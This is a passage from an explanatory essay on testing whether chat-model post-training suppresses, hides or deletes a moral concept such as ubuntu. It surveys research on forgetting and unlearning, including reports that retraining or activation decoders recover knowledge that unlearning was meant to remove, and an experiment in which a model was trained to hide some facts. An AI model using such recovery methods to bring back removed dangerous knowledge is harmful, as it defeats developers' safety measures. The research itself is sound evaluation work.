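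The new dilemmas should test consequences of the concept that the training cases don't reveal. If all the training cases are about money and show the duty to give growing with what the giver can spare, a model could learn that as a rule of thumb. The test should therefore include the cousin who fails a year and hides it, and check whether answers recommend deciding by agreement, which no training answer mentioned. If the chat model does better on these dilemmas after 40 cases than the control does after 400, it probably isn't relying on the training cases alone.

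With 100 test dilemmas, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The score also depends on which training cases are used, so the tester should repeat the experiment with different sets. The tester should run the same search over training settings for both models, since a badly chosen learning rate could make either one look slow to learn.

### Choosing a control

For facts, this test can be done without a separate control. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrain a model on some facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from them. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help a model work out the year of another, so if it recovers the second date, it must have held it already. They checked this with invented birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% after training on a sample,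 compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

Retraining a model on some cases of a moral concept and testing it on others can't show whether the model still had the concept or learned it again, because the cases share a rule and learning some of them should help with the rest. Deeb and Roger acknowledge the same difficulty for abilities such as coding.

The cleanest control is a second model trained on the same corpus without the texts about ubuntu and given the same post-training. The filter has to catch letters and court rulings that reason from ubuntu without naming it. If it misses many of them, the control will have learned part of the concept, and the comparison will understate how much faster the original model relearns it. Filtering out most writing about kinship as well would leave the control without ordinary background knowledge and make the difference look too large. Training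 a second large model is also very expensive.

A cheaper method uses the chat model as its own control. The tester teaches one copy ubuntu and another copy an invented concept, such as orveth, the view that people repay gifts only by giving to strangers. Both copies start with the same general skill. But the two concepts must be equally hard to learn, so the tester again needs several invented concepts, some close to familiar ideas. The tester could also check that the concepts are equally hard by teaching them to a small model trained without texts about ubuntu, which should learn both at about the same speed. Outsiders can sometimes run this test on closed models, since some developers let customers fine-tune them.

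Teaching a model orveth and then training it to drop orveth may not reliably show how a deleted concept behaves in the relearning test. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that in two models that process both images and text, knowledge from fine-tuning collapsed within the first pass of training meant to remove it, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly. Orveth might therefore disappear under training that ubuntu would survive.

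### When general skill looks like memory

A control model trained on a filtered corpus may learn more slowly than the chat model in general. The tester can check this by teaching orveth to both models. Suppose the chat model needs 200 cases to learn it and the control needs 400. General skill then accounts for a twofold difference in speed. The chat model learned ubuntu ten times as fast as the control, which leaves a fivefold difference that may come from earlier training on the concept.

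*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) compared retraining speed with a baseline in small models trained on an artificial grammar. When fine-tuning had hidden an ability, retraining restored it in 100 to 1,000 steps, far fewer than the baseline needed. Retraining took about 3,000 steps when the model had only a weakly relevant ability. An intermediate speed in the ubuntu test might likewise mean that the model has something related, such as a general idea of family duty, but not the concept itself.

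### Forgetting that retraining reverses

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found that a model can fail most questions about facts it still holds. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then on questions about them, such as where each person was born. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

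They then retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and the copy that had finished the new training recovered to 96%. If anything, these figures understate the gap, because an answer counted toward the 10% if its first token was correct, but toward the recovery scores only if the whole answer was correct.

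Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to a loss of task alignment, the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. In their account, the first 150 steps mostly undid what the model had learned about how to answer the original questions.

The retraining in this experiment was not brief. It used half of the original questions, equivalent to all the questions about 50,000 people. But Zheng and colleagues also report a much smaller repair to a Llama 2 chat model that had stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. Training it on ten examples of refusal raised its safety score from 0% to about 99%.

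They also found that performance on old tasks returned after training on unrelated ones, which suggests another check for ubuntu. The tester can train the chat model on dilemmas about promises, with answers that never use ubuntu, and then test it on dilemmas about family money. If ubuntu returns, the model can't have learned it from this training.

### How a common shift hides old facts

New training can hide old facts by moving all their representations in the same direction. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, worked out how this happens, again using invented biographies. They split the possible answers to each question, such as the list of cities for hometowns, in half. One group of people had answers only from the first half, and another group had answers only from the second. After the model had learned the facts about both groups, they trained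 it on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half.

Recall of the first group went through three phases:

| Phase | Recall of the first group | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Falls quickly, before the model has learned most of the new facts | All old representations shift towards the new answers |
| Recovery | Partly returns, with no retraining on old facts | Training withdraws much of the shift |
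| Erosion | Declines slowly and permanently | Changes specific to each fact build up |

The collapse hardly affected the second group, whose answers came from the same half as the new ones. When the new answers came from both halves, forgetting was slow and steady, with no collapse.

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a much simpler model with three features: questions that share a common structure, new answers concentrated in one region, and normalisation, which rescales each activation to a fixed length. When they removed any one of these features, the three-phase pattern no longer appeared.

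In the simple model, a vector called a key represents each question:

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

Here μ is the part that all questions share, e is the part specific to one question, and α sets the balance between them. "Where does Natalie come from?" and "Where does Wayne come from?" differ in e but have the same μ. When training corrects the model's answer about a new person, it also moves the activation for every question with a similar key. Early in training, all the corrections push towards the same half of the cities, so their common part adds up. To a close approximation, the activation for each old fact moves at the rate

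−α · (average error on the new facts)

The formula contains nothing specific to any one old fact, so the shift affects all the old facts in the same way. Suppose the model gives the correct city, Boston, a score of 8, other cities in Boston's half 3, and cities in the other half 4. If the shift adds 6 to every city in the other half, those cities score 10 and the model answers wrongly, but Boston still scores higher than every other city in its half. In the experiment with biographies, the model recalled only 12% of the first group's facts at the lowest point, yet for 86% of them it still ranked the correct answer first within its half.

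Normalisation first strengthens the shift and later reverses it. If the part of an activation that is specific to one fact has length 1 and the shift, at right angles to it, has length 3, rescaling the whole to length 1 shrinks the specific part to about 0.32. Early on, this helps the model with the new people, because the specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift shrinks those too, so training starts to undo it and the old facts become readable again. The small changes specific to each old fact are not reversed in this way, and they accumulate until they erode the fact.

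Palit and colleagues confirmed the cause by subtracting the common part of the change in the model's scores, which removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. They then trained OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, on new facts about invented people. Its recall of 422 facts it had mostly known fell from 87% to 28%. When they removed the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix, recall rose to 77%. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

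The type of new fact determined whether the model recovered without help. Some of the old facts came back as training continued when the new facts were about invented people, whose names give no clue to their employers or cities, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. A product's type hints at its maker, so the shared direction kept helping the model with the new facts, and training created no pressure to remove it.

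This mechanism may also explain why training on a few old cases can bring back others. In the simple model, including 16 of the 128 old facts throughout the new training raised the lowest recall of the other old facts from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%, because it did little to prevent erosion. Including a single old fact had almost no effect, so a relearning test with only one ubuntu case could easily fail to detect a concept that was still there.

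### From facts to a moral register

Post-training may hide ubuntu in the same way. Requests for advice about family money have much the same structure, and the example answers may mostly use one moral register, that of budgets, boundaries and self-care. Because these models are transformers, which have normalisation layers, training on these answers could shift the activations for all such requests towards that register, while the model could still tell an ubuntu answer from one based on family loyalty.

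If so, the shift would probably last. A request for family advice predicts the register of the expected answer, much as a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared direction would stay useful. More training of the same kind wouldn't bring ubuntu back, but training on a few cases that reward it might.

This is an inference from experiments on facts, and it could be wrong. An ubuntu answer and a budgeting answer share many words, so they don't occupy separate regions of the vocabulary as the two halves of the cities did. Post-training also covers many tasks, which may not all change the weights in the same direction. Palit and colleagues describe their simple model as deliberately extreme and expect the recovery to be weaker on real data, although the collapse may be more general. Anyone with the weights of both the base and chat models could test this by removing the strongest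 direction of the post-training change from each matrix and repeating the Durban question. If ubuntu returned without any retraining, the weights must have held it.

### Training on the model's own answers

Some kinds of post-training disturb old abilities much less than others. Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2026) trained Llama and Qwen chat models on one task at a time and measured the average change in their scores on other tasks. After training on general-knowledge questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 38.5 points on the other tasks with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but gained 0.2 with reinforcement learning. After training on instruction following, it lost 27.8 points with SFT and 3.4 with reinforcement learning.

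The main reason appears to be on-policy data, meaning answers that the model itself writes during training. In the SFT runs, a larger model wrote the answers. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. SFT on fixed answers from the model's own starting version still caused forgetting, but SFT on answers that the model rewrote before each pass through the data caused little or none.

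This suggests that SFT on other models' answers is more likely than on-policy reinforcement learning to cause lasting damage to the concept of ubuntu. DPO often uses a fixed set of answers, so it may not protect the concept in the same way. However, Chen and colleagues measured forgetting on tasks that the training didn't cover, whereas preference tuning covers requests for advice and can reward the model for leaving ubuntu out. They also based rewards on whether answers were correct, which isn't possible for moral advice. A lower score after SFT may mean the model has lost access to the concept, even if training didn't delete it.

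### When developers try to remove knowledge

Unlearning is a harder test of whether training deletes knowledge, because it aims to remove chosen knowledge, such as private or dangerous information, while leaving other abilities intact. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then retrained it on some of the targeted facts and tested it on the rest. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

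That percentage includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, recovering 88% of that score would mean scoring about 70%. Guessing alone would score 25%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the recovery to about 83%, so most of the knowledge still survived.

The results differed for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a short round of fine-tuning. Under two of the three methods, it recovered less than 35% of its accuracy, and lucky guesses could account for much of that. Unlearning can therefore make some knowledge very hard to recover, and perhaps delete it.

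More recent unlearning methods also leave much of the targeted information in the model. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained small decoders on the activations of models that had undergone unlearning. The decoders recovered targeted information that the models no longer gave in their answers. On a set of news articles, five existing methods cut a score for verbatim recall from 56.3 to between 0 and 22.5. After 75 steps of retraining on a small part of the targeted text, the scores rose to between 39.5 and 78.9. Two scores ended above the original 56.3, so the retraining must have taught some of the text again. The study's own method, which also trains against such decoders, limited the score after retraining to 26.8.

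If training that aims to remove knowledge usually leaves most of it recoverable, preference tuning seems less likely to delete a concept by accident. It doesn't target ubuntu, and it can succeed by changing which answer the model tends to give. In one of Dierking and colleagues' experiments, opposing values recovered quickly after recognition training, which fits this view, though the experiment had no control.

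### Whether a rare concept survives as well

The argument from unlearning is weaker for rare knowledge. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, showing some ten times as often as others. They applied unlearning to questions about either the frequent or the rare biographies, and accuracy on those questions fell below 20% in both cases. But when the researchers then gave the smallest model the start of a biography to complete, it scored about 20 points higher on the frequent biographies than on the rare ones. Larger models showed the same pattern, as did OLMo-7B with real facts, such as capital cities, where the common facts appeared at least 100 times as often in the training text as the rare ones.

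Ubuntu may therefore be easier to damage than individualism or family loyalty. But Krishnan and colleagues didn't retrain the models afterwards, so the rare facts may have been deleted or may only have become harder to reach.

One of their methods is closer to ordinary post-training than the others, because it trained the small models to answer "I don't know" rather than training them directly against the correct answer. The models stopped answering the questions but could still complete at least 98% of both the frequent and the rare biographies. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that the models just memorised the new reply, which had never appeared in pretraining. Answers about budgets and boundaries do appear in pretraining and vary from case to case, so training on them may change the weights more. Still, the result suggests that teaching a model a different answer can leave rare knowledge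 intact.

Commercial post-training can also be much longer than these unlearning runs, so erosion has more time to build up. Accidental deletion therefore seems unlikely for a concept that a large model learned well, but more plausible for one that a small model learned from a few documents.

Slow relearning doesn't prove deletion either. Deeb and Roger point out that if a model hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. They tried to create a difficult case by training a model to hide some invented birthdays while still giving others. Its accuracy on the hidden ones fell to 35%, but retraining quickly restored it to 83%. Before accepting slow relearning as evidence that ubuntu was deleted, the tester should try several sets of training cases and a range of training settings. The tester should also check that the same procedure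 quickly restores a comparably rare concept that the chat model is known to have kept.

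## Reaching a verdict and judging what it means for users

After the retraining test, the tester has results from both models and must decide which of the five states they fit. The tester can reach most verdicts with only some of the tests.

| Base model, given help | Chat model, unprompted | Chat model, prompted | Relearning by the chat model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any result | Uses the concept fairly often | Uses it | No need to test | Default use |
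| Any result | Rarely or never uses it | Uses it | No need to test | Default suppression |
| Any result | Rarely or never uses it | Fails | Faster than the control | Access loss |
| Uses it | Rarely or never uses it | Fails | No faster than the control | Deletion |
| Fails, and learns it no faster than the control | Rarely or never uses it | Fails | No faster than the control | Never learned |

"Prompted" covers only prompts that contain none of ubuntu's reasoning, such as "What would ubuntu suggest?" If a prompt includes a definition or worked examples, success is evidence that the model retained the concept only if the model does clearly worse on an invented concept with the same help.

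If a concept is missing from the post-trained model, the base model's results show whether post-training deleted it or the model never learned it. For the other verdicts, they show only whether post-training is the cause.

The table has no column for recognition because it is mainly a shortcut. If the chat model reliably picks out ubuntu answers, the tester can rule out deletion without retraining.

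### Three worked cases

All the numbers in this table are invented. A model that guessed would score about 25% on recognition. The last three rows give the number of training cases each model needs before it applies ubuntu to 75% of new dilemmas.

| Test | Suppression | Access loss | Never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, unprompted | 20 in 500 | 20 in 500 | 0 in 500 |
| Chat model, unprompted | 1 in 500 | 0 in 500 | 0 in 500 |
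| Base model, ubuntu named | 93% | 88% | 6% |
| Chat model, ubuntu named | 91% | 20% | 5% |
| Base model, recognition | Not run | 78% | 27% |
| Chat model, recognition | Not run | 27% | 24% |
| Base model, cases needed | Not run | Not run | 290 |
| Chat model, cases needed | Not run | 30 | 280 |
| Control, cases needed | Not run | 300 | 300 |

In the suppression case, default use of ubuntu falls from 4% of answers in the base model to 0.2% in the chat model. If both models used it at the same rate and the answers were independent, the base model would produce at least 20 of the 21 uses only about once in 95,000 tries, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. When the prompt names ubuntu, the chat model uses it in 91% of its answers. The tester can therefore conclude that post-training suppressed the concept rather than deleting it, and can skip the remaining tests.

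The odds of an ubuntu answer fell by a factor of about 21 on ordinary prompts but only 1.3 on prompts that name the concept. If preference tuning alone had caused the change, βΔ in the reweighting formula would be about 3.0 for ordinary prompts and 0.3 for those that name ubuntu. In this case, post-training penalised bringing up ubuntu unasked but hardly penalised using it when the prompt named it.

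The access-loss case is harder to judge because judges accept 20% of answers as ubuntu when the prompt names it, which could be partial success. To check, the tester replaces the name with a made-up word that looks Zulu. Judges still accept 15% of those answers as ubuntu, presumably because the model writes something warm about family whenever the prompt contains such a word. With 200 answers per prompt, the five-point difference has a margin of error of about seven points, so the real name may add nothing. The other prompts in the series do no better, and recognition is close to chance.

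The results so far would look the same if post-training had deleted the concept, but retraining distinguishes deletion from disuse. The chat model needs 30 cases to learn ubuntu, and the control needs 300. The tester also teaches both models orveth, the invented view about repaying gifts to strangers, which takes the chat model 250 cases and the control 310. General learning speed therefore explains only a factor of 1.2 of the tenfold difference, and the rest probably comes from what the chat model had already learned about ubuntu.

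In the never-learned case, the base model also fails, so post-training had nothing to delete. The base model was given the same prompts as the chat model, plus a few question-and-answer examples to show the format, but it reached only 6% when the prompt named ubuntu. It then needed about as many training cases as the control.

### When a test is missing or the results conflict

Someone who stopped after the first two rows of the suppression case could truthfully report that post-training cut the use of ubuntu by 95%. Readers would probably conclude that the model had lost the concept, although anyone could get the model to use it again by typing one word.

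Without retraining, lost access looks like deletion. Retraining without a control is nearly as bad, since relearning ubuntu from 30 cases sounds fast but would mean little if a model that had never been trained on the concept needed only 35. Testers also need the base model to distinguish a concept that was deleted from one that was never learned, and outsiders who test a commercial assistant usually can't get it.

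Some results stay ambiguous even after every test. Suppose a model uses ubuntu in 50% of its answers when the prompt names the concept. It might use it in half its answers to every dilemma, or in 95% of answers about family money and 5% of answers about whom an employer should lay off. In the second case, the model has a narrower concept than the average suggests, and the tester should report the topics separately. The verdicts might even differ, with suppression for family money and access loss for layoffs.

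An intermediate relearning speed, such as 120 cases against the control's 300, is ambiguous too, because the chat model might have kept a damaged version of ubuntu or only a related idea such as family duty. If the retrained model still tells the man to pay in the dilemma with the richer uncle, it has probably been building on family duty.

Deletion is the least secure of the five verdicts because it depends on a series of failures to find the concept. "No sign of retention under these tests" describes the result more accurately.

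### Which repair fits which verdict

If post-training has only suppressed the concept, the easiest fix is a system prompt, a standing instruction that an assistant's operator places before every conversation. It changes no weights, and the operator can remove it at any time.

System prompts that only name a culture work inconsistently. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured the distance between models' cultural profiles and those of several countries, with and without a system prompt for each country. For GPT-5, the prompt cut the distance to India from 187 to 128 and to China from 237 to 181, but hardly changed the distance to Japan (255 to 253) or Iran (202 to 203). The prompt for Iran brought GPT-5 closer to India than the prompt for India did. The prompt for Japan moved DeepSeek V3.1 much closer to Japan (252 to 98), but the prompt for France moved it further from France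 (153 to 209).

The change can also be shallow. For *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), researchers had Indian participants write with suggestions from Sarvam-M, an Indian model. Telling the model that its user was Indian produced more mentions of Indian foods, festivals and the like, but the researchers found that the deeper cultural biases remained. An instruction that describes the missing consideration will probably work better than one that describes the user. For the Durban question, it might read: "When someone asks about money and relatives, consider whether the family treats the expense as a shared undertaking."

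A developer can instead change the default by training, for example with the stance-distribution matching that Dierking and colleagues propose. For a single prompt, the best compromise between reward and the target mix of views is

new share ∝ (share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the strength of the penalty for departing from the target. In the suppression case, the chat model's share is 0.2%. If the developer set the target at the base model's 4%, an α of 0.5 would raise the share to about 0.9%, and an α of 0.9 would raise it to about 3%. The penalty has to be strong to undo most of the suppression. In practice, Dierking and colleagues apply the target to all the relevant prompts together. The model can then use ubuntu often for dilemmas that suit it and seldom for others, and doesn't have to vary its answer each time someone repeats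 a question.

The developer also needs good example answers, which copying what people write may not provide. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of narrowing, in the style of advice. They sorted replies to personal problems on Reddit into five styles, including supportive, challenging and purely practical ones. Between 91% and 99.8% of replies from three leading models were supportive, compared with 46% of human replies. In Olmo 3, the supportive share rose from 27% in the base model to 70% after SFT and 74% in the final model.

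Training Olmo 3's chat model to imitate the human replies brought the variety back but made the advice worse. Replies that challenged the person asking often became cynical. In a blind comparison, 178 people experienced in giving advice ranked each imitation model above the original chat model only about a quarter of the time.

Kumar and colleagues got better results when they used the human replies only as a guide to the approach and had the model write the advice. They trained it on the answers whose approach was closest to the human one, then used reinforcement learning to improve quality. A second group of 159 raters expected this model to give more long-term help than the original, but also saw more potential for harm in its answers. For ubuntu, this suggests asking people who live by the concept to supply the reasoning and using the model to word it. However, the raters were all based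 in the United States, and a style of advice is simpler to teach than a moral concept.

Access loss calls for training that makes the model respond to the concept again. Recognition training did this for common values in Llama-3.1 and left the model's default largely unchanged. If it also worked for ubuntu, the problem would change from access loss to default suppression. The man in Durban would then get an answer that used ubuntu if he asked for one, and the developer would have to decide separately whether to change the default.

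New data about a concept is necessary only if post-training deleted the concept or the model never learned it. More data does little to fix suppression. If extra texts doubled the base model's use of ubuntu from 4% to 8% and post-training stayed the same, the chat model's use would rise only from 0.2% to about 0.4%. A system prompt can't bring out a concept that the model doesn't have, so the model would probably give answers about family loyalty with the word "ubuntu" added.

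In *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that fine-tuning on survey data only partly reduces models' reliance on Western norms, and they argue that broader datasets alone can't produce cultural competence. Survey answers record people's conclusions but not their reasoning. A model trained on them might learn that many South Africans support their relatives without learning when ubuntu would excuse someone from doing so. Letters, court rulings and recorded family discussions would be more useful, if the people concerned agreed to their use.

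### A missing concept and a crowded-out one

A model can still use a moral concept that post-training has only suppressed. How much this should reassure people who need the concept depends partly on what they lose when the model doesn't use it. Philosophers have debated a similar question about people since Miranda Fricker introduced the term "hermeneutical injustice" for the wrong someone suffers when unfair gaps in a society's shared concepts stop them from understanding their own experience or explaining it to others.

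Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, describes Fricker's main example, Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University's nuclear physics department because a superior kept making sexual advances. When Wood applied for unemployment insurance, she had to give a reason for leaving. The concept of sexual harassment was not yet in common use, so she wrote "personal reasons", and her claim failed. Fricker considers this gap an injustice because women had too little say in shaping the concepts used in law and by employers.

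Falbo argues that hermeneutical injustice does not require a gap in people's concepts, so a concept that a model has but suppresses could still be an example. When Chanel Miller accused Brock Turner, a swimmer at Stanford University, of sexual assault, everyone involved had the concept of a rapist. Many people still resisted applying it to Turner, even after his conviction, because they saw a "golden boy" with a scholarship and a promising future. In Falbo's view, this image crowded out the accurate concept. Falbo calls this positive hermeneutical injustice, because it results from the presence of a distorting concept, and uses "negative" for injustice that results from a gap.

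Falbo's argument depends on the difference between having a concept and applying it where it fits. Someone can know what a fruit is and still not count an avocado as one, because avocados go into savoury dishes. Similarly, in the suppression case, the model reasons well about ubuntu when asked about it, but treats a question about a cousin's school fees as a problem of budgeting and boundaries and doesn't mention ubuntu.

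*Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, describes hermeneutical injustice as exclusion from forming, accessing or applying the concepts one needs. In a language model, these three forms of exclusion roughly match never having learned a concept, access loss and default suppression, respectively. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) applies the term "hermeneutical injustice" to the first form, where the training data for a language lacks the words or ideas that its speakers need.

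The comparison has two weak points. First, Wood's whole society lacked the concept of sexual harassment, whereas millions of South Africans have the concept of ubuntu even if a chat model doesn't use it. Second, Falbo's cases involve concepts that are oppressive as well as dominant, but "healthy boundaries" is useful advice for many people, including some whose relatives exploit them. It would distort the Durban man's situation only if it made his wish to pay look like a weakness to overcome. An answer that merely started with the budget would be incomplete, but calling that an injustice would need further argument.

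A related idea is hermeneutical excess, in which a society gains a harmful concept that describes nothing real and blurs people's understanding of an accurate concept they already had. Critics give the example of "nonconsensual sex", a label some American colleges have applied to sex with an unconscious person. They object that the label presents rape as a milder offence and so changes what people think rape is.

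Advice about boundaries doesn't fit this description, because boundaries are real. But suppose assistants began to describe all support for relatives as "guilt giving", assuming that guilt is the only reason anyone supports a cousin. A model asked about ubuntu by name might then explain it as the social pressure that causes guilt giving. A judge who checked only whether the answer discussed ubuntu would count it as a success, and the tester would report that the concept was suppressed when the model's version of it was corrupted. Testers therefore need to check the reasoning behind high scores on named prompts, as they would for any other result.

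### When the user doesn't have the word

Two works on generative AI bring these ideas closer to the Durban case. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) distinguishes two hermeneutical wrongs. In "generative hermeneutical ignorance", a model lacks the understanding needed to represent a group's experience. The paper's example is a set of AI-generated group photographs in which Native Americans, Japanese warriors and others from the past all wear broad, modern American smiles. In "hermeneutical access injustice", people get unequal access to knowledge because of who they are or which language they use. In one study the paper cites, GPT-3.5 gave higher death tolls for Israeli airstrikes when asked in Arabic than when asked in Hebrew.

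A suppressed concept fits the second description better, because the model has the knowledge but only some users receive it. Kay and colleagues also criticise fine-tuning that replaces diverse voices with a single "neutral" one, which they regard as the voice of the dominant group. They propose research into identifying and preserving diverse voices. Such research could help with suppression and access loss, but it can't preserve a concept the base model never learned.

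Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, goes further, arguing that a model can help destroy a concept it can define. Mollema takes four ideas from the Akan people of Ghana. Okra is what gives life to the body, and sunsum is a person's activating principle. Mogya is blood, understood as the social side of a human being, and ntoro is what a father passes on spiritually to his children. In July 2025, Mollema asked ChatGPT questions such as "What gives life to the body?" and "How does fatherhood shape children?" None of the answers used the Akan ideas.

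Mollema considers it "beside the point" that models can define these words, because models don't use them to explain anything unless asked. Mollema calls the resulting harm "generative hermeneutical erasure". As people rely more on assistants to learn and to interpret their lives, they have fewer occasions to use their own concepts, which gradually fall out of use. The danger is greatest when the assistant acts as a tutor. On this argument, a model could retain a concept in its weights and still help to erase it among people.

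One objection is that people everywhere share most of what they know, so models trained mostly on Western text still serve others well. Mollema replies that a model will repeat this shared knowledge because it is the most common, and that erasure affects distinctive knowledge.

The argument is plausible but largely untested. A few questions to one assistant show that it omits Akan ideas by default, but not that Ghanaians who use it stop thinking in those terms. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who use assistants heavily and compare them with similar people who don't. Families, churches and schools also pass on moral ideas, and people who use a concept every day at home may well keep it even if a chatbot leaves it out.

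The more immediate problem is that a concept that appears only on request mostly reaches people who already know about it. Mollema notes that a user has to know enough to press a model for a different view. Suppose 1,000 people ask the model in the suppression case the Durban question, and 50 of them mention ubuntu. About 46 of those 50 will get an answer that uses the concept, compared with about two of the other 950. Roughly 96% of the ubuntu answers will therefore go to people who had already thought of it.

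The other 950 are affected differently. Many South Africans know the word but don't expect a chatbot to connect it to a house deposit, so they lose a reminder. Others live by the idea without using the word, as some people in Phaswana's research may. If the assistant describes their problem only in terms of boundaries, they may have trouble saying what is wrong with the advice. Someone in Leeds who has never come across the idea loses the chance to learn it.

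Users who don't know the word can still give the model clues. But *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports that models don't apply the cultural context they infer from clues such as names, phone numbers and postal codes. A user could also ask what several moral traditions would advise, which requires no knowledge of any particular one. An assistant could offer to do this at the end of an answer about family money. Researchers can measure how well this would work, and the result matters more to these users than the 91% for prompts that name ubuntu.

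### Reasons to leave a concept out by default

An assistant can't include every moral idea in every answer, so it needs some default. Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be useful when the model has no information about the user, as long as the user can override it. Their example is an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan.

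That comparison works because vegans know they are vegan and know the word for it, but the man in Durban may not realise there is anything to override. The need for a default also doesn't justify any particular one. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) argues that a language model has no unbiased, neutral position to speak from. If so, advice built on budgets and boundaries is one moral outlook among several, and a developer who makes it the default should have a reason, such as that most users want it or that it does the least damage when wrong.

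Mollema doesn't ask for Akan answers by default either, so it is still unclear what a better answer would look like. Liu and colleagues point out this difficulty but still urge critics to describe the better answer as precisely as they can. This is fairly easy for the Durban question, where the answer could keep its budget and add: "Some people in your position would see your cousin's schooling as partly their own project. If you do, it may be worth working out with the family who can contribute what." These two sentences apply the concept without assuming that the man accepts it.

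The stronger worry is that an assistant will guess at users' culture and answer with a stereotype. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that OLMo often brought up books and films about Black people, and health risks more common among them, even when users had said they belonged to a different racial group. An assistant that brought up ubuntu with every user who had a Zulu surname would make the same kind of mistake.

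Even a correct guess about someone's culture doesn't show what that person wants. *Whose Norms?* (2026) asked 200 people in five countries, including South Africa, to rate separately how important it was to follow cultural expectations and to follow personal preference. The man in Durban might know exactly what his family expects and want help refusing.

In the global survey reported in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), participants considered inaccurate results about their culture more harmful than no result. In every country, more than 20% thought generative AI should never represent certain aspects of culture, such as religious artefacts. These answers support leaving a concept out when the model understands it badly, as in the access-loss and never-learned cases. They give less support for leaving it out in the suppression case, where the model reasons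 well about ubuntu when asked.

An assistant can avoid much of the guessing about a user's background by choosing moral concepts that fit the problem. Shared obligation is relevant to paying a cousin's school fees whether the user lives in Durban or Leeds. The assistant can also ask, "Does your family see this as something you're all paying for together?", since the answer would be more informative than a surname or postal code.

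Finally, some moral ideas should be rare in a model's answers. One is the belief that a family must punish a daughter who marries against its wishes. If this belief appeared in 4% of a base model's answers about marriage and 0.2% of the chat model's, few people would want the old rate back. The tests would return the same verdict as for ubuntu, because they measure whether a model has a concept and when it uses it, not whether the concept is good. For the belief about punishing daughters, a verdict of "only suppressed" would be worrying, since a user could bring it back with a single sentence.

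Deciding which rare ideas deserve a place therefore takes a moral argument about each one. There is a good case for including ubuntu, because South Africa's Constitutional Court has relied on it and many people organise their lives around it. But an assistant that raised ubuntu more often would also need to be able to explain the objections of critics such as Eze, especially to someone whose relatives are using the word to demand money he can't spare.
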